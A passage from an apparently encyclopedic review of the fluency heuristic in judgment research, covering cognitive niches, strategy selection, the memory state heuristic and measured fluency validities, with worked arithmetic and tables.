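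Speed, effort and accuracy can influence the choice of strategy only when niches overlap, because otherwise only one strategy is available. Some overlap is likely. For the pair P and S, a person could use either a recalled fact or a 480 ms difference in retrieval speed, and the model of memory doesn't specify which to prefer. By 2016 Link and colleagues, including Marewski and Schooler, described selection in two steps. Memory first restricts the set of strategies a person can apply, and speed, effort and accuracy then influence the choice among those that remain.

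Pohl and colleagues read *Cognitive niches* as agreeing with them that people use the fluency heuristic in only a small portion of the pairs to which it applies. In all three experiments in *Cognitive niches*, participants took the recognition test after making the comparisons, which tends to shrink the gaps between recognition times. The pairs that still pass the 100 ms limit probably had the largest gaps to begin with, and those are the pairs where people are most inclined to go by speed. Testing in this order could therefore overstate use of the heuristic, which makes a low figure more convincing.

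However, the heuristic may be less useful for obscure names. Pachur discusses a model by Erdfelder and colleagues in which recognition speed depends mainly on how certain a person is of having met a name before. People respond fastest when they are certain and slowest when they are unsure and have to guess. If that is right, speed separates well-known names from vaguely familiar ones well, but is much less useful for ranking the vaguely familiar ones. Under ACT-R, speed distinguishes better between weak memories, except for the very weakest, where predicted times level off. The best pairs for the heuristic should then be names that a person recognises with confidence but knows nothing else about.

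### How many pairs remain

Arithmetic indicates how small the niche is. Suppose a person recognises 30 cities, knows at least one fact about 16 of them, and knows only the names of the other 14. The 30 cities make 435 pairs.

| What the person knows | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about both cities | 120 | 28% |
| Facts about one city | 224 | 51% |
| No facts about either city | 91 | 21% |

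The person merely recognises both cities in 21 per cent of the pairs. If latencies differ noticeably in 80 per cent of these, the average in Pohl and colleagues' data, the niche contains about 17 per cent (.21 × .80) of all pairs of recognised cities.

The 80 per cent is an average for all recognised pairs, and the share with a noticeable gap could be higher or lower among merely recognised ones. If every merely recognised pair had a noticeable gap, the niche would reach its upper limit in this example, 21 per cent. The size of the niche depends more on how much the person knows, because the share of pairs in which they know no facts about either city is roughly the square of the share of cities they know no facts about. If the person merely recognised 10 of the 30 cities, such pairs would make up 10 per cent of the total, and if they merely recognised 21, 48 per cent. The heuristic should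 therefore be most useful to people who have heard of many things but know little about them, such as newspaper readers thinking about a foreign country.

The niche is an even smaller share of all pairs, including those with unrecognised names. In Hertwig and colleagues' data, the fluency heuristic applied to 23 to 33 per cent of all pairs. If people recognised both objects but knew nothing else about them in a fifth of those pairs, the niche would be about 5 to 7 per cent of all pairs.

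The benefit is modest. With a validity of .60, the heuristic gains ten percentage points over guessing in 17 per cent of the recognised pairs, which adds 1.7 points to accuracy across all of them. This small gain does not count against the rule if the person would otherwise have to guess in those pairs, but a defence based on this niche supports a much smaller claim than the original definition, which covers every pair of recognised objects with a noticeable difference in recognition speed.

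The smaller claim also implies a rate of use. If people went by speed alone only when they merely recognised both cities, a person like the one in the example would use the heuristic in 21 per cent of the pairs to which it applies. Published estimates of actual use run from 16 to 23 per cent. But different assumptions about the person's knowledge would have given a different figure, and even an exact match would not show that people go by speed in these particular pairs. To test that, researchers would have to compare use in merely recognised pairs with use in the others.

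### What chooses the tool

Marewski's dissertation acknowledges that the toolbox approach assumes people select a heuristic appropriate to the task, although relatively little was known about how they do it. A person might compare the advantages and disadvantages of each rule before using one. But that comparison is also a strategy, so the person would need a reason to use it instead of another, and so on without end. Carefully comparing strategies would also take more effort than the fluency heuristic saves.

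One reply is that people learn from feedback. They use a rule more often if it has worked well for them, and they don't need to calculate anything in advance. Link and colleagues cite research by Rieskamp and Otto, who developed a learning theory of this kind called SSL, as evidence that people can adapt their strategies to the structure of an environment. *When to use which heuristic* (2015) grants that SSL and a related theory, RELACS, can explain how people adapt to homogeneous environments, but it proposes a different theory based on rational metareasoning, which means choosing a way of thinking by weighing its likely benefit against the time and effort it takes. According to this theory, people gradually learn to make rational use of fallible heuristics.

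A person may know a great deal about the recognised cities in one pair and only the names of those in the next, so learning to favour one strategy for all pairs would not be enough. They would have to learn that recognition speed is worth using when they know nothing else about the cities.

Learning is also slow when a rule is only slightly better than chance. Suppose a person answers 20 questions with a rule whose validity is .60 and finds out each time whether the answer was right. The rule has about a one in four chance of being right ten times or fewer, and so looking no better than a coin toss. After 100 questions, the chance that it looks no better than a coin toss is about 3 per cent. People seldom get that much feedback about the populations of foreign cities. They could perhaps learn from other domains that familiar names tend to belong to larger things, but they would then be relying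 on a general belief about fame, not on this rule's record in this environment.

In Marewski and Schooler's reply, people have less to learn about which rule to use because what they can remember largely determines the choice. A person who recognises both names can use any facts that come to mind or, if none do, choose the name they recognised faster. They find out which rules are available by trying to remember, so no separate process has to check.

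This avoids the regress for many pairs, but it conflicts with part of the argument that the heuristic saves effort. A person can find out that no facts are available only by looking for some, which takes time. Hertwig and colleagues praise the heuristic for sparing people this search. People who go by speed before looking for facts save the effort but may ignore something better, while those who look first still do better than guessing but save little. Time pressure could reconcile using the heuristic only when facts are unavailable with saving effort, because someone who has to answer at once can still go by speed but may have no time to recall facts. Hertwig and colleagues found that people's fast choices in particular agreed with the heuristic, which fits this account.

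The availability of facts also does not explain why a person with no facts would go by speed instead of guessing, or what a person would do with facts about only one of the two cities. In the example with 30 cities, the person had facts about only one city in about half of all pairs.

Marewski and Link (2014), in *Strategy selection*, review eight kinds of approach to the problem of how people select a strategy, including cost–benefit, learning and memory approaches, and conclude that it is "far from being resolved". Work on cognitive niches has since made limited progress. Link and colleagues call their 2016 simulations exploratory and leave predicting which strategy people will use as a goal for later research. *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies*, which uses internet data to simulate when people could apply different fact-based rules, concludes only that the pattern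 of information in the environment "might" restrict the problem. Both works model which strategies a person could use, without testing which one the person does use.

It is also possible that people have no toolbox of strategies. Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018) point out in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem* that many frameworks explain why people adapt so well to different tasks by assuming they have a repertoire of strategies. Hilbig and Pohl, whose experiments on decision times Pachur discusses, preferred models in which a person accumulates all kinds of evidence until one object is far enough ahead. In such a model, people don't select a strategy, and retrieval speed is at most one piece of evidence they combine with whatever else they know.

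## The case against: other information does the work

The psychologists Benjamin Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Rüdiger Pohl argue that people often choose the name they recognize faster for reasons other than speed, such as facts they know about the city. Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, had already raised this objection to studies of the recognition heuristic, which confounded recognition with other cues.

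Consider again the person who recognises 30 cities and knows facts about 16 of them. Suppose this person never uses speed. When they know facts about both cities, they choose by those facts and are right 75 per cent of the time. When they know facts about only one, they choose that one, and its name is the faster of the two in 75 per cent of such pairs. Otherwise they guess. If fluency validity is .60, their choices in 100 pairs look like this:

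| What the person knows | Pairs | Choices that match the faster name |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about both cities | 28 | 15 |
| Facts about one city | 51 | 38 |
| No facts about either city | 21 | 11 |

The person's choices match the fluency heuristic's predictions 64 per cent of the time, although the person never uses the heuristic. Most of the excess over 50 per cent comes from pairs in which the person knows about only one city.

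### A rule based on the alphabet

In 2010 Hilbig illustrated the problem with a deliberately absurd rule for judging which of two cities is larger, based on the alphabetical order of their names. It works for almost every pair, including pairs of unknown cities, because it only requires that the names be spelled differently. The rule matched roughly 60 per cent of people's choices, although nobody supposes that people judge population this way.

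A match of this size can arise by coincidence if people usually pick the larger city and alphabetical order happens to agree with size in that set of cities. Suppose people, using what they know, are right in 80 per cent of pairs, and an alphabetical rule is right in 65 per cent. The formula for coincidental agreement then gives .80 × .65 + .20 × .35 = .59.

Such luck is not especially rare in a small set of cities. Twenty cities make 190 pairs, and if alphabetical order is unrelated to population, an alphabetical rule has about an 11 per cent chance of being right in at least 60 per cent of them. The chance is about 23 per cent if the researcher would also have accepted reverse alphabetical order. With 100 cities, it is below 1 per cent even if either order counts.

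A validity of .60 in one small set of objects is therefore weak evidence that a cue is informative, and an accordance of 60 per cent is weak evidence that anyone uses it. But retrieval speed is less arbitrary than alphabetical order. Larger cities tend to be mentioned more often, and people tend to retrieve names faster when they have come across them more often. Retrieval speed has also predicted better than chance for companies and musicians as well as cities. No known mechanism links the first letter of a city's name to its population, so an alphabetical rule that works in one set of cities should fail in the next. Hilbig's example does little to weaken the case that retrieval speed is an accurate cue, but it does undermine the use of that accuracy and of matching choices as evidence that people follow the rule.

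Defenders of heuristics have objected to their critics' standards, though in a dispute mainly about recognition. Hilbig and Richter, in *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, commented on Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people use fast and frugal heuristics. A reply, *Towards competitive instead of biased testing of heuristics* (2011), objects to holding one model to an unrealistic measure of success while preferring an unspecified rival. It adds that no known model of judgment predicts 96 per cent of choices correctly. It recommends as an example a comparison in which Marewski and others tested the recognition heuristic against five models that weigh several cues. The recognition heuristic predicted people's inferences best.

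The same approach would test the alphabetical rule against the fluency heuristic on pairs where the two give different answers. Even if each matched 60 per cent of choices overall, the fluency heuristic could match far more of the choices in those pairs. That result would eliminate the alphabetical rule as an explanation, but not the facts people know about the cities, which often favour the name they recognise faster.

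### Certain, unsure and certain not

The critics' most developed alternative is the memory state heuristic. Erdfelder, Küpper-Tetzel and Mattern (2011) proposed it in *Threshold models of recognition and the recognition heuristic* as an extension of the recognition heuristic that would make a separate fluency heuristic unnecessary.

Erdfelder and his co-authors start from the fact that people who say they have heard of a city may be certain or may be guessing. The same is true of people who say they have not. They therefore distinguish three memory states, from highest to lowest: certain recognition, uncertainty and certain rejection.

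The states come from an established theory of recognition memory, the two-high-threshold model. Let r be the probability that a person is certain of recognising a name they have met before, and g the probability that they say yes when unsure. The probability that they say yes to such a name is then

r + (1 − r)g.

If r is .60 and g is .50, this comes to .60 + .20 = .80, so a quarter of the yes answers are guesses. A person can also say yes to a name they have never come across, but only by guessing. They guess yes to such a name with probability (1 − d)g, where d is the probability that they are certain the name is new.

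According to the memory state heuristic, people tend to choose the object in the higher state, and do so more often when the states are further apart. If both objects are in the same state, the heuristic gives no answer, so people use facts or guess.

In this account, speed reflects certainty, because people who are unsure need extra time to guess. Someone who recognises San Francisco in 620 ms and San Antonio in 1,100 ms is probably more certain of San Francisco and tends to choose it for that reason. They need not notice the difference in speed, and Erdfelder and colleagues assume that people can use their memory states without being aware of them.

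Under the memory-state heuristic, two recognised names can differ by at most one step, with one certain and the other uncertain. The heuristic therefore predicts only a weak preference for the faster name. It predicts a stronger preference for a recognised city when the person is certain of recognising it and certain that the other is new. If a person is certain of both names, as with two famous cities, a noticeable gap of 200 ms in recognition time should make no difference to the choice, whereas the fluency heuristic predicts that the person will pick the faster one.

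Erdfelder and colleagues first tested the idea with 161 people, mostly students, who chose between German stocks. When people recognised only one stock, they chose it 78.5 per cent of the time if they had recognised it quickly and 74.3 per cent if they had recognised it slowly. They also chose it more often when they had been quick to judge the other stock unrecognised (79.5 per cent) than when they had been slow (73.3 per cent). Both differences are small but in the predicted direction.

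Another part of the experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers told one group that 60 per cent of the stocks would be well known and the other that 40 per cent would be. The first group said yes more often but chose the recognised stock about as often as the second. Erdfelder and colleagues took this as evidence that guesses about recognition do not influence choices. However, the information was true, so the first group also saw more well-known stocks, which alone could explain the extra yes answers.

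### Three recognition tests a week apart

Response times are only a rough guide to memory states, so for the main test of their theory in *The memory state heuristic*, Castela and Erdfelder (2017) asked 39 students in three sessions, a week apart, whether they had heard of various American cities before the experiment. Three yes answers indicated certain recognition, three no answers indicated certain rejection, and a mixture indicated uncertainty. In the first session the students also judged which of two cities had more people, and the analysis used 240 of these pairs.

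Castela and Erdfelder then used a statistical model to estimate how often people chose by the difference in memory state alone, rather than by knowledge. As predicted, people relied on this difference most when the two states were furthest apart. The estimate was .88 when a student was certain of recognising one city and certain that the other was new, .55 when one city was certainly recognised and the other uncertain, and .46 when one was uncertain and the other certainly new. The corresponding estimates in a second experiment were .86, .63 and .56.

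The figures of .55 and .63 matter most for the fluency heuristic, because two recognised names can differ by at most that one step in memory state. But they apply to only a minority of recognised pairs. In the first experiment, students recognised about half the cities at the first session and about 40 per cent in all three, so roughly a fifth of the recognised names were uncertain. If names pair up at random, about 33 per cent of recognised pairs contain one certain and one uncertain name, and students would choose by memory state in .33 × .55, or 18 per cent, of all recognised pairs. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 22 per cent.

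These rough results fall within the range of 16 to 23 per cent that researchers have estimated for use of the fluency heuristic, as does the 21 per cent expected if people go by speed only when they merely recognise both cities. We therefore cannot tell from an overall rate of about a fifth whether people respond to speed or to certainty.

In *The Memory State Heuristic*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Castela (2016) acknowledges two limitations. The analyses pooled all participants' answers, which can bias the estimates if participants differ. The results also do not rule out that memory strength varies continuously, with no boundaries between states. On that view, a weakly remembered name would produce slow and inconsistent answers, and people would still prefer the more strongly remembered city. The experiments provide clearer evidence that memory strength influences choices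 than that there are exactly three memory states.

### Two unknown names

*Further evidence for the memory state heuristic* (Castela and Erdfelder, 2017) tested a prediction that the fluency heuristic does not make. When a person recognises neither city, a slow "no" to the question of whether they recognise it is more likely than a quick one to come from uncertainty, which is a higher memory state than confident rejection. The memory state heuristic therefore predicts that the person will prefer the city they rejected more slowly.

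Seventy-five students judged every possible pair within sets of 20 world cities, 20 celebrities and 20 rivers. The table shows how often their choices matched the memory state heuristic's predictions.

| | Both recognised: chose the faster | Neither recognised: chose the slower | One recognised: chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World cities, by size | 60% | 55% | 83% |
| Celebrities, by success | 60% | 55% | 85% |
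| Rivers, by length | 67% | 54% | 81% |

All the percentages are reliably above 50, and the preference is much weaker when the person recognises both objects than when they recognise only one. People also favoured the faster of two recognised names in each of 14 older data sets, and reliably favoured the slower of two unrecognised names in 12 of them.

The figures for two recognised names are accordance rates, so the critics' own objection applies to them. The imaginary person who ignored both speed and memory state reached 64 per cent. The figures for unrecognised names are better evidence, because people know few facts about objects they have never heard of, but the effect is small, at four or five percentage points. Larger differences in response time also went with stronger preferences, especially when people recognised both names. Castela and Erdfelder had not predicted that the effect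 would be stronger there. One possible reason is that people also know facts about the names they recognise fastest.

Brain recordings challenge the claim that one rule explains both recognition-based and fluency-based choices. Schwikert and Curran (2014), in *Familiarity and Recollection in Heuristic Decision Making*, recorded the brain's electrical activity while people compared cities and found markedly different responses for the two kinds of choice. A single memory process would not obviously produce that difference. The memory state heuristic could still explain it, because the heuristic allows people to use facts when they are certain they recognize both names, and recalling facts should produce different brain activity from finding a name familiar.

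Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, applied the idea of memory states beyond paired comparison, to people's tendency to believe statements they recognise. They found that the underlying memory state affects how strong that tendency is.

### Weighing speed with facts

People may also use speed as one piece of evidence among several. Suppose speed has a validity of .60 and the presence of an airport has a validity of .75, and the two are otherwise independent. Speed alone then gives odds of 1.5 to 1 (.60/.40) for the city recognised faster, and the airport alone gives odds of 3 to 1 (.75/.25) for the city that has one. If both favour the same city, the odds multiply to 4.5 to 1, a probability of .82. If they conflict, the odds are 2 to 1 (3/1.5) for the city with the airport.

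In both cases the person chooses the city with the airport, as they would if they ignored speed. Speed changes only how confident they should be. It can change the choice when the facts nearly cancel out. If only the other city has a university, a cue with a validity of .70, the facts alone give the city with the airport odds of only about 1.3 to 1, and speed is enough to reverse the choice. A person who weighs evidence like this would seldom choose by speed alone, even though they always take it into account.

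A person with a rough ordering of the objects would also not need many separate facts. They might sense that Chicago is among the largest American cities, that Tucson is somewhere in the middle and that Roswell is small, without being able to say why. Because people hear more about large cities, this ordering would usually match how quickly the names come to mind. The two would differ for a place like Roswell, whose name may come to mind quickly for reasons unrelated to its population.

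Evidence from the critics, however, counts against the simplest version of the weighing account. If people weigh facts against recognition, they should rely on recognition alone less often when they know something about the recognised object. Castela, Hilbig and others reanalysed 16 data sets and found the opposite. Castela reports that estimated reliance on recognition averaged .77 when people knew more about the recognised object and .57 when they knew only its name. The memory state heuristic predicts this pattern if people are more often certain of the names they know something about.

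This result concerns pairs with only one recognised name, where reliance on facts is hard to separate from reliance on recognition. A person who knows that one city has an airport, and knows nothing about the other, will usually choose the first whether they rely on that fact or on recognition alone. The statistical model separates the two by assuming that facts are as accurate in these pairs as when both names are familiar. If people's facts nearly always favour the recognised city, some reliance on facts could look like reliance on recognition. The weighing account remains a serious alternative when both names are recognised, since a person can know facts in favour of either one.

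### The 2008 dispute about plausibility

Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), in *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, concluded that several fast and frugal heuristics are not plausible descriptions of the mind. Part of their argument was that people would need an automatic counter of frequencies to know which cues to consult first. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008), in *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition*, replied that only a few heuristics put cues in order, and that people can learn an order from others or from experience without counting automatically. This part of the dispute hardly affects the fluency heuristic, which uses only one cue.

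Dougherty and colleagues raised a second objection, about memory. They argued that recognition depends on familiarity, which varies continuously, so a rule that treats all recognised names alike misrepresents it. They simulated a person who always chooses the more familiar of two names. The simulation could reproduce results that researchers had attributed to the recognition heuristic, and it could also choose between two recognised or two unrecognised names.

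Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that the recognition heuristic describes how people use the output of memory, not memory itself, and that Schooler and Hertwig had already built the heuristic into ACT-R. Separating the two is reasonable for recognition, although it leaves open why people trust some recognised names more than others. The objection applies less to the fluency heuristic, because retrieval speed varies continuously with activation. A more serious challenge to the fluency heuristic is that people might respond directly to how familiar a name feels. Familiar names also come to mind quickly, so a preference for the faster name can't distinguish between the two explanations.

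### Where the two sides part

Critics can accept that retrieval speed predicts size or success somewhat better than chance, but they have less reason than defenders to be impressed. A small advantage in one set of objects may be luck, and a person who knows useful facts can often do better without using speed. Both sides need data to establish how large the advantage is and how far it extends across different kinds of objects, because a theory of memory can't settle either question.

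The sharper disagreement is over whether people ever choose by recognition speed alone. Defenders only have to show that people sometimes do, preferably in pairs where they have nothing better to go on. Critics can accept that speed influences choices, since it could reflect certainty or people could weigh it with other evidence.

Defenders also expect people to rely less on speed where it is misleading, but a drop in accordance would not be enough to show this. If someone knows that Denver is high up, their choices will match speed less closely when they compare cities by altitude than when they compare populations, even if they never used speed for either question.

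The two sides also differ less over rationality than they appear to. Erdfelder and colleagues, like the defenders, ask what would suit a person with a human memory in a particular environment. They conclude that a well-adapted person should give little weight to a yes that was only a guess. A stricter standard would require people to combine all the relevant evidence they have, which would make choosing on speed alone a mistake whenever a better fact is available. Choosing on speed can still be ecologically rational if finding that fact takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

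## How far above chance retrieval speed predicts the right answer

In the first of their four studies, Hertwig and colleagues measured the recognition latencies of 160 students in Basel. The researchers formed the pairs and calculated fluency validity from the latencies, without asking the students to compare anything.

The study covered five sets of objects, called environments: the 118 American cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the 100 German companies with the highest revenue, the 106 music artists with the highest record sales in the United States, the 50 richest athletes and the 100 richest people in the world. Fluency validity was above .50 in all five. It was highest for the cities, at .66, and lowest for the companies and the music artists, at .58. Recognition validity was higher than fluency validity in every environment.

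The results for athletes and billionaires are based on very few names. On average, students recognised about 13 athletes (26 per cent) and 11 billionaires (11 per cent), which make 78 and 55 pairs, compared with about 900 pairs of recognised companies. The billionaires were also the only group whose names students took longer to recognise than to reject (1,591 ms against 1,176 ms), so even the names they knew did not come to mind readily. Hertwig and colleagues dropped both groups from their next two studies.

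Fluency validity rose with the gap in latency. In their second study, Hertwig and colleagues split each student's pairs into two halves, one with smaller gaps and one with larger gaps. For cities, validity was .55 in the first half and .71 in the second. They expected this because a large gap usually means that one city's name is much more prominent, so the cities probably differ a lot in size too. For companies (.56 and .60) and music artists (.53 and .57), the increase was only .04, which could easily be chance.

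### Later measurements

Pohl and colleagues collected the validities that other researchers had reported by 2016 and added their own. They cite .55 from a city-name experiment by Volz, Schooler and von Cramon (2010) and a mean of .62 from Herzog and Hertwig's (2013) overview of 25 data sets, *The ecological validity of fluency*.

| Source | Data | Fluency validity |
|---|---|---|
| Hertwig and colleagues, first study | five environments | .58 to .66 |
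| Volz and colleagues | cities | .55 |
| Schwikert and Curran | American cities and countries, two experiments | .57 and .60 |
| Herzog and Hertwig | 25 data sets | mean .62 |
| Pohl and colleagues | 18 data sets | mean .57, range .44 to .67 |

The difference between the two means matters because both are close to chance. A validity of .62 is 12 percentage points better than guessing, and one of .57 is only seven.

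The difference between the two means could be luck, though that isn't very likely. A range of .44 to .67 suggests that validities vary between data sets with a standard deviation of about .06. If the data sets were independent and varied this much, means based on 25 and 18 of them would differ by .05 or more only about one time in a hundred. But the 18 sets are not independent, because five of them used celebrities from the same list of 100 and several others drew on the same list of large world cities.

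One of the celebrity experiments asked which person was older, and there is little reason to expect retrieval speed to predict age. But including that experiment barely affects the mean validity. Even if it had the lowest validity, .44, the other 17 experiments would average only .58.

The choice of materials is a more plausible explanation. Hertwig and colleagues state that they picked five environments where they expected retrieval fluency to be effective. This is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it tends to produce high figures. If the materials for many of the 25 data sets in the 2013 overview were chosen the same way, its mean also overestimates the figure for environments in general. Most of Pohl and colleagues' 18 sets come from experiments on the recognition heuristic, whose designers needed a criterion that recognition would predict and had less reason to care whether speed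 predicted it too.

Some of the 18 sets also made the comparisons hard. One used the 14 most populous cities of Poland and Austria, excluding the largest, and three others used 20 or 25 of the world's 61 most populous cities. The 118 American cities, by contrast, ranged from just over 100,000 inhabitants to about eight million. A cue that separates New York from a city of 100,000 may not help much with two cities of similar size.

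The timing of the recognition test may also have contributed. In 15 of the 18 sets, some participants took the test only after the comparisons, which tends to bring latencies closer together. The same random variation in reading and pressing keys would then reverse the order of more pairs.

All but one of Pohl and colleagues' 18 data sets appeared after the 2013 overview, so the two collections overlap little, if at all. Together, their 43 validities average .60. This is probably the best single estimate for the kinds of objects psychologists tend to use, but it may be too high for other kinds.

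### Why speed predicts less than recognition

The fluency heuristic applies only when a person recognises both names, which rules out the easiest comparisons. Hertwig and colleagues explain this by treating the recognition threshold as if it were the median of memory strength. The recognition heuristic then applies to pairs with one name from the stronger half and one from the weaker half, while the fluency heuristic applies to pairs with both names from the stronger half. Memory strengths within that half cover a narrower range, so differences between them are less informative about the criterion.

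A calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that memory strength and the criterion follow normal distributions and correlate at r, that a person recognises exactly the stronger half of the names, and that speed reflects memory strength perfectly. Then

recognition validity = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2)

fluency validity = 1/2 + (2/π) · [arcsin(r) − arcsin(r/√2)].

The table also shows how accurate a person would be if they could choose the stronger memory in every pair, whether or not they recognised the names.

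| Correlation r | Accuracy in all pairs | Recognition validity | Fluency validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .67 | .73 | .60 |
| .7 | .75 | .83 | .66 |

These figures are close to those from Hertwig and colleagues' third study, in which 80 students in Berlin compared objects. For companies, recognition validity was .74 and fluency validity was .60. For cities, they were .84 and .67. Recognition can therefore be a good cue even when speed is a poor one, although both depend on the same link between memory and the criterion, so a fluency validity of .60 does not mean that people's memories reflect company sizes poorly.

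The close match is partly luck. Random variation in latencies lowers fluency validity, and excluding pairs with gaps of less than 100 ms raises it. The calculation ignores both effects, which may have roughly cancelled out in Berlin.

They did not cancel out in Schwikert and Curran's experiments. The participants, University of Colorado students, recognised about four-fifths of the names, so the recognised names covered a wider range of memory strengths. Recognition validity was .76 in both experiments. With that figure and a lower threshold, the same kind of calculation gives a fluency validity of about .64, but Schwikert and Curran measured .57 and .60. The narrower range therefore explains only part of why speed predicted the right answer so poorly there.

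For music artists, recognition hardly predicted the right answer. In Berlin its validity was .57, compared with .56 for retrieval speed. When memory is only weakly related to the criterion, both rules are close to chance, and restricting the range makes little further difference.

### Mentions that do not match the criterion

Hertwig and colleagues counted mentions of each object in texts published between 2000 and 2004 in COSMAS, a large archive of German print media. Having more mentions predicted the higher criterion value most reliably for the American cities, where fluency validity was also highest. The link was weaker for companies and music artists, where fluency validity was lowest.

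This is not surprising for music, because the criterion was sales in the United States from 1958 to 2003, while the students lived in Switzerland and Germany. An American country singer may have sold tens of millions of records and rarely been mentioned in German newspapers. For companies, newspapers probably write more about a carmaker than about a wholesaler with the same revenue. In both cases, a person could retrieve the more frequently mentioned name faster every time and still often choose wrongly.

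Fluency can also predict a criterion for reasons unrelated to mentions. Hertwig and colleagues cite Alter and Oppenheimer (2006), who found that companies with simpler names and more pronounceable stock codes did better just after their shares began trading. The fluent names seem to have helped raise the share price. That would be a reason to trust fluency when predicting the first days of trading, but it wouldn't show whether companies with fluent names have higher revenue.

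### Noise in the latencies

Hertwig and colleagues timed each name only once per student in their first study, so a lapse of attention or a slow keystroke can change the measured order of two names. If the true retrieval times of two names differ by 150 ms, and the other influences on each latency vary randomly with a standard deviation of 200 ms, the truly slower name will appear faster in about 25 per cent of the pairs that pass the 100 ms limit. If the true order had a validity of .65, the measured order would then have a validity of .75 × .65 + .25 × .35 = .58.

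These numbers are invented, but they show that noise could account for a shortfall like the one in Colorado. The measured validities may also underestimate how useful speed is to the person, because someone who feels that a name came to mind quickly may be responding to retrieval time alone, not the time it took to find the key.

In their second study, Hertwig and colleagues also calculated validity from the students' own judgments of which name they had responded to faster. It was .65 for cities, .58 for companies and .52 for music artists, compared with .64, .58 and .55 from the measured latencies. The students' judgments were about as informative as the latencies, and for music artists they were not reliably better than chance. However, the students were asked about the speed of their whole response, so their judgments may not have isolated how easily each name came to mind.

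### Extra right answers per 100 pairs

To compare rules across a whole task, one also needs to know how often they apply. Compared with guessing, a rule adds

applicability × (validity − .50)

to the share of right answers. For the students in Berlin, this gives the following numbers of extra right answers per 100 pairs.

| | Fluency heuristic | Recognition heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | .23 × .17 = 3.9 per 100 | .47 × .34 = 16.0 per 100 |
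| Companies | .30 × .10 = 3.0 per 100 | .45 × .24 = 10.8 per 100 |
| Music artists | .33 × .06 = 2.0 per 100 | .39 × .07 = 2.7 per 100 |

The fluency heuristic added about four, three and two right answers. Its validity was lowest for music artists, although it applied to them most often. For cities and companies, it added about a quarter as many right answers as the recognition heuristic, because it applied to fewer pairs and was less accurate when it applied.

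The gain can be larger for people who recognise more names. In Schwikert and Curran's first experiment, students recognised both names in 74 per cent of pairs, and 70 per cent of these pairs had a noticeable gap in retrieval speed. With a validity of .57, choosing the faster-retrieved name could have added 3.6 right answers per 100 pairs. In the second experiment, where validity was .60 and 87 per cent of the gaps were noticeable, it could have added about six.

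But these figures apply only if the person would otherwise guess, which seems unlikely for American students comparing American cities. The Berlin students did not just guess either. When they recognised both objects, their own choices were right 71 per cent of the time for cities, 58 per cent for companies and 59 per cent for music artists. If they had always gone by speed where it applied, they would have been right 67, 60 and 56 per cent of the time in those pairs. Across all pairs, this would have lowered their score by about one right answer in 100 for cities and music artists, and raised it by less than one in 100 for companies.

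### Speed against knowledge

Students could have based some of those choices on retrieval speed. Pohl and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate knowledge validity, which is how accurate people are when they rely on what they know. Across their 21 data sets, which include Schwikert and Curran's, knowledge validity averaged .65 and ranged from .57 to .74. It was higher than fluency validity in 16 of them.

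Knowledge is usually the better guide, but its average advantage is only about eight points, and in five data sets it had none. People's knowledge is also less accurate than the available facts would allow, because it has gaps and some of what they believe is false. Pohl and colleagues note that most of the facts Gigerenzer and Goldstein used for German cities had validities between .71 and .91. Those figures assume that a person knows the fact correctly for both cities, and they cover only pairs where the fact favours one of them.

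In Schwikert and Curran's second experiment, students said after each recognition judgment whether they could remember specific details about the place or only knew that they had heard of it. Schwikert and Curran then estimated both validities separately for three kinds of pair.

| What the student remembered | Fluency validity | Knowledge validity |
|---|---|---|
| Details about one place only | .64 | .72 |
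| Details about both places | .59 | .67 |
| No details about either place | .56 | .60 |

Retrieval speed predicted the right answer most often when students remembered details about only one of the two places. This fits the range explanation, because such pairs tend to combine a well-known place with a more obscure one. Students also recognised places faster the more details they could remember about them. But knowledge was also most accurate in these pairs, so students had the least need to rely on speed there.

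The last row weakens the defence that confines the heuristic to merely recognised objects. In the earlier example of a person who recognises 30 cities, a validity of .56 instead of .60 would reduce the gain from 1.7 to about 1 right answer per 100 recognised pairs.

The knowledge validity in that row is .60, even though these students said they remembered no details. In the model, knowledge covers every choice not attributed to speed alone. Students may have had a vague sense of which place was bigger, or may have used something they did not think of as a detail, such as the sound of the name. Whatever they used was better than guessing and at least as accurate as speed, so other people who merely recognise both names may have a slight advantage over guessing too. But this is a single experiment with 34 students, and Schwikert and Curran caution that results from splitting up the model in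 this way are only suggestive.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

Retrieval speed clearly predicts the right answer better than chance in the environments researchers have used most. In Schwikert and Curran's first experiment, the average validity of .57 was 13 standard errors above .50. That standard error was calculated across students, so other students would probably get a similar result with the same 100 cities and 100 countries. Testing more students would not show whether speed works as well for bridges, universities or newspapers.

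Researchers would have to sample environments as carefully as they sample people. They could, for example, draw criteria at random from an almanac and test each one whether or not they expected fluency to predict it. They would also need to decide beforehand whether the name retrieved faster should have the higher or the lower value. Otherwise they could turn a validity of .44 into one of .56 by reversing the rule after seeing the data.

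If validities varied with a standard deviation of .06, as they seem to in Pohl and colleagues' data, 36 environments would be enough to estimate the mean to within about .02. Validities in a random sample of environments would probably vary more, so the same precision would require more environments. The mean would probably also be lower, because random sampling doesn't screen out criteria unrelated to fame.

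The lists should also include lower-ranked items. Apart from the American cities, Hertwig and colleagues' environments contained only the most successful 50 to 106 of their kind, and most of Pohl and colleagues' sets came from similar lists. People seldom have to compare only the largest or richest. A wider range of sizes should make retrieval speed a more accurate guide, although people would recognise fewer of the names and so could use speed less often.

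Within each environment, researchers could report validity separately for merely recognised pairs, as Schwikert and Curran did. If it were usually close to .56, the heuristic would add very little in the pairs where people have the fewest other strategies available. Researchers could also time each name in several sessions weeks apart and average the latencies. If averaging raised validity in a group like the Colorado students from below .60 to about .64, noise would be the main reason for the shortfall. If validity stayed the same, better timing would not help, and the shortfall would come from what people remember or how often they come across the names.

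## Whether people choose by retrieval speed alone

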